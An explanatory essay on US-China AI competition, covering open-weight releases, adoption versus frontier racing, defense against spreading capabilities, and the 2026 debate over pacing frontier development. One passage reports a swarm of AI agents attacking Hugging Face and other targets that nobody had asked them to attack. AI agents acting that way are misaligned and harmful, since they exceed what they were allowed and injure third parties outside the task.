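Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Selina Xu argued in the New York Times in 2025 that the United States should share more of its AI technology and research, because those who adopt and spread a technology fastest have historically had the advantage. Their premise supports publishing model weights if free models win users. It doesn't require publishing the best model, because an older one may be good enough for most users. Anthropic objects that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

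A follower also loses less by publishing than a leader does, because it has no lead to give away. Chinese companies' openness is therefore weak evidence that American ones should copy it. Anthropic reported in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models private, as one would expect from companies nearing the frontier. But Moonshot's plan to publish K3's weights two months later didn't fit that pattern.

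### Racing to spread AI instead of training the largest model

Someone who thinks returns are flattening can oppose a race to train the largest model and still favor a race to adopt AI. Suppose that next year's model does a job 5% better than this year's and that a quarter of companies use AI. Switching to the better model raises the value of AI to the economy by 5%. Getting another quarter of companies to use the existing model doubles it, if they benefit as much as the first group. Flattening shrinks only the first gain. It also makes adoption safer, since a company that reorganizes around today's model has less reason to fear that next year's will make the effort worthless.

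This becomes a reason to hurry, not just to adopt AI, if early movers gain a lasting advantage. For instance, customers may find it costly to switch, or companies may take years to learn how to use AI well. Xu thought China might have a small advantage in applications, but called the question unsettled. He cited Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese company 01.ai, who argued that Chinese engineers would work long hours to cut running costs and that the mobile internet boom had trained many good product managers.

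Amodei is the clearest critic of treating AI as a matter of trade policy, in which a country tries to "diffuse our technology stack around the world". His June essay compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The comparison holds only if AI progress is steep and its military payoff is large, and people who believe progress is flattening deny both. The disagreement is mostly about progress. Amodei's own company, Anthropic, counts domestic adoption and global distribution among the four fronts of the contest, and concedes that China could make up for weaker models by spreading them faster.

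Supporters of adoption don't have to favor selling chips, because an American company can rent out its models abroad while the government keeps the hardware from China. "Flood the zone" combines adoption with chip sales, but the case for exporting chips to a rival is strong only if extra compute would do little to help the rival catch up.

### Defending against capabilities that will spread anyway

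Fast diffusion weakens the case for speed, but it also means dangerous abilities will soon reach people who want to misuse them. Suppose attackers get a hacking ability six months after the leader does and defenders need 12 months to repair vulnerable software, so the software is exposed for six months. Doubling the lead or halving the repair time would eliminate that exposure. Someone who thinks leads are hard to extend should prefer to spend on repairs.

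Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is an example of using a head start for defense. With access to the model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Somebody had to build the model first, so the frontier still matters for defense. But the benefit came from how Anthropic used its head start, and a longer one would have added little once the repairs were done.

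Bauschard asks whether a lead works outside a benchmark, whether the other side can counter it, and whether it will outlast the next model release. He wants democracies to have competitive defenses but doubts that ranking higher on a leaderboard provides them. Favoring defense is hardest to justify in biology. Amodei notes that attackers with biological weapons have a strong advantage over defenders, so a few months of warning may not help much. People who believe capabilities spread quickly therefore have more reason in biology than elsewhere to want dangerous capabilities delayed for everyone.

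### The 2026 argument over slowing down

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI development. On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

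Amodei proposed first placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, then coordinating with China. He distinguished pacing from a pause because companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that pacing is easy to endorse because nobody has settled what it means. In the Council on Foreign Relations article *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin considers a slowdown unlikely because the companies' incentives still push them to compete.

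Everyone in this argument agrees that the American lead is short, but they draw different conclusions from it:

| Who | What a narrow lead means to them |
|---|---|
| Johnson | There is no room for a moratorium |
| Amodei | Democracies can slow down, but only by the length of their lead |
| Lifland | The lead is too short for the years of slowdown needed, so a deal with China is necessary |
| Parrack | The lead in months matters less than the lead in compute, so the United States can afford to slow |

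For Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, even Amodei's limited version gives too much away.

Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to make AI safer. But according to Bauschard, he also said democracies can't slow by more than their lead without letting China pass them. If the lead is four to eight months, they can't get a year or two on their own. Either the lead has to grow, which is what export controls are for, or China has to slow down as well. In November, Amodei (2026) asked for both in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, along with laws to limit how fast AI could improve itself. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

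Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied on December 1 for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research only as fast as needed to avoid losing. He and Amodei have similar views on the danger of falling behind China and disagree mostly about how long safety research needs.

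Whether slowing down would forfeit the lead depends on why the lead is short. In a forum post titled *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask instead what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones and those derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. Only the homegrown capabilities would keep advancing at their old speed after a slowdown.

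Under Gan's equation for copying, two followers with the same lag today can end up in different positions if the leader slows down. Of two followers that are both about eight months behind, one might do research at only 13% of the leader's pace and close about a tenth of the gap each month by copying. The other might do research at 70% of the leader's pace and close less than 4% of the gap each month by copying. If the leader halves its pace, the first follower's gap shrinks to about three and a half months of progress at the leader's old pace and stays there, while the second follower overtakes the leader after about two years.

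Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, assume something like the first case when they argue that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and steal. Parrack relies on compute instead. He estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart would do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, so it could slow down now and still match its rival's pace with a fraction of its chips. This strategy would fail if export controls didn't hold or, as Parrack discusses, if China pooled its compute in one project and American companies couldn't.

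Many Chinese commentators see no real conflict between the American camps. In Qi's article, Chinese experts say that both want to contain China and differ only in method. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) accuses the companies of protecting their market dominance and points out that they are still adding computing power and releasing models. Global Times is state media and has an interest in weaker American controls. Companies that wanted to slow down but didn't trust their rivals to do the same would also be expected to behave this way.

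Still, the suspicion makes an agreement harder. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, while Anthropic wants controls to secure a lead of a year or more. Salib would use the threat of throttling to push China toward a mutual deal, which implies that Washington would ease the pressure in return. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged both governments to start smaller by using their September talks to discuss loss of control and how to moderate the speed of development. Bauschard warns that if Chinese leaders expect an overwhelming American lead, they may act before it arrives, for example against Taiwan. On that view, a narrow lead is safer than a wide one, and a policy that widens the lead could cause the conflict it was meant to prevent.
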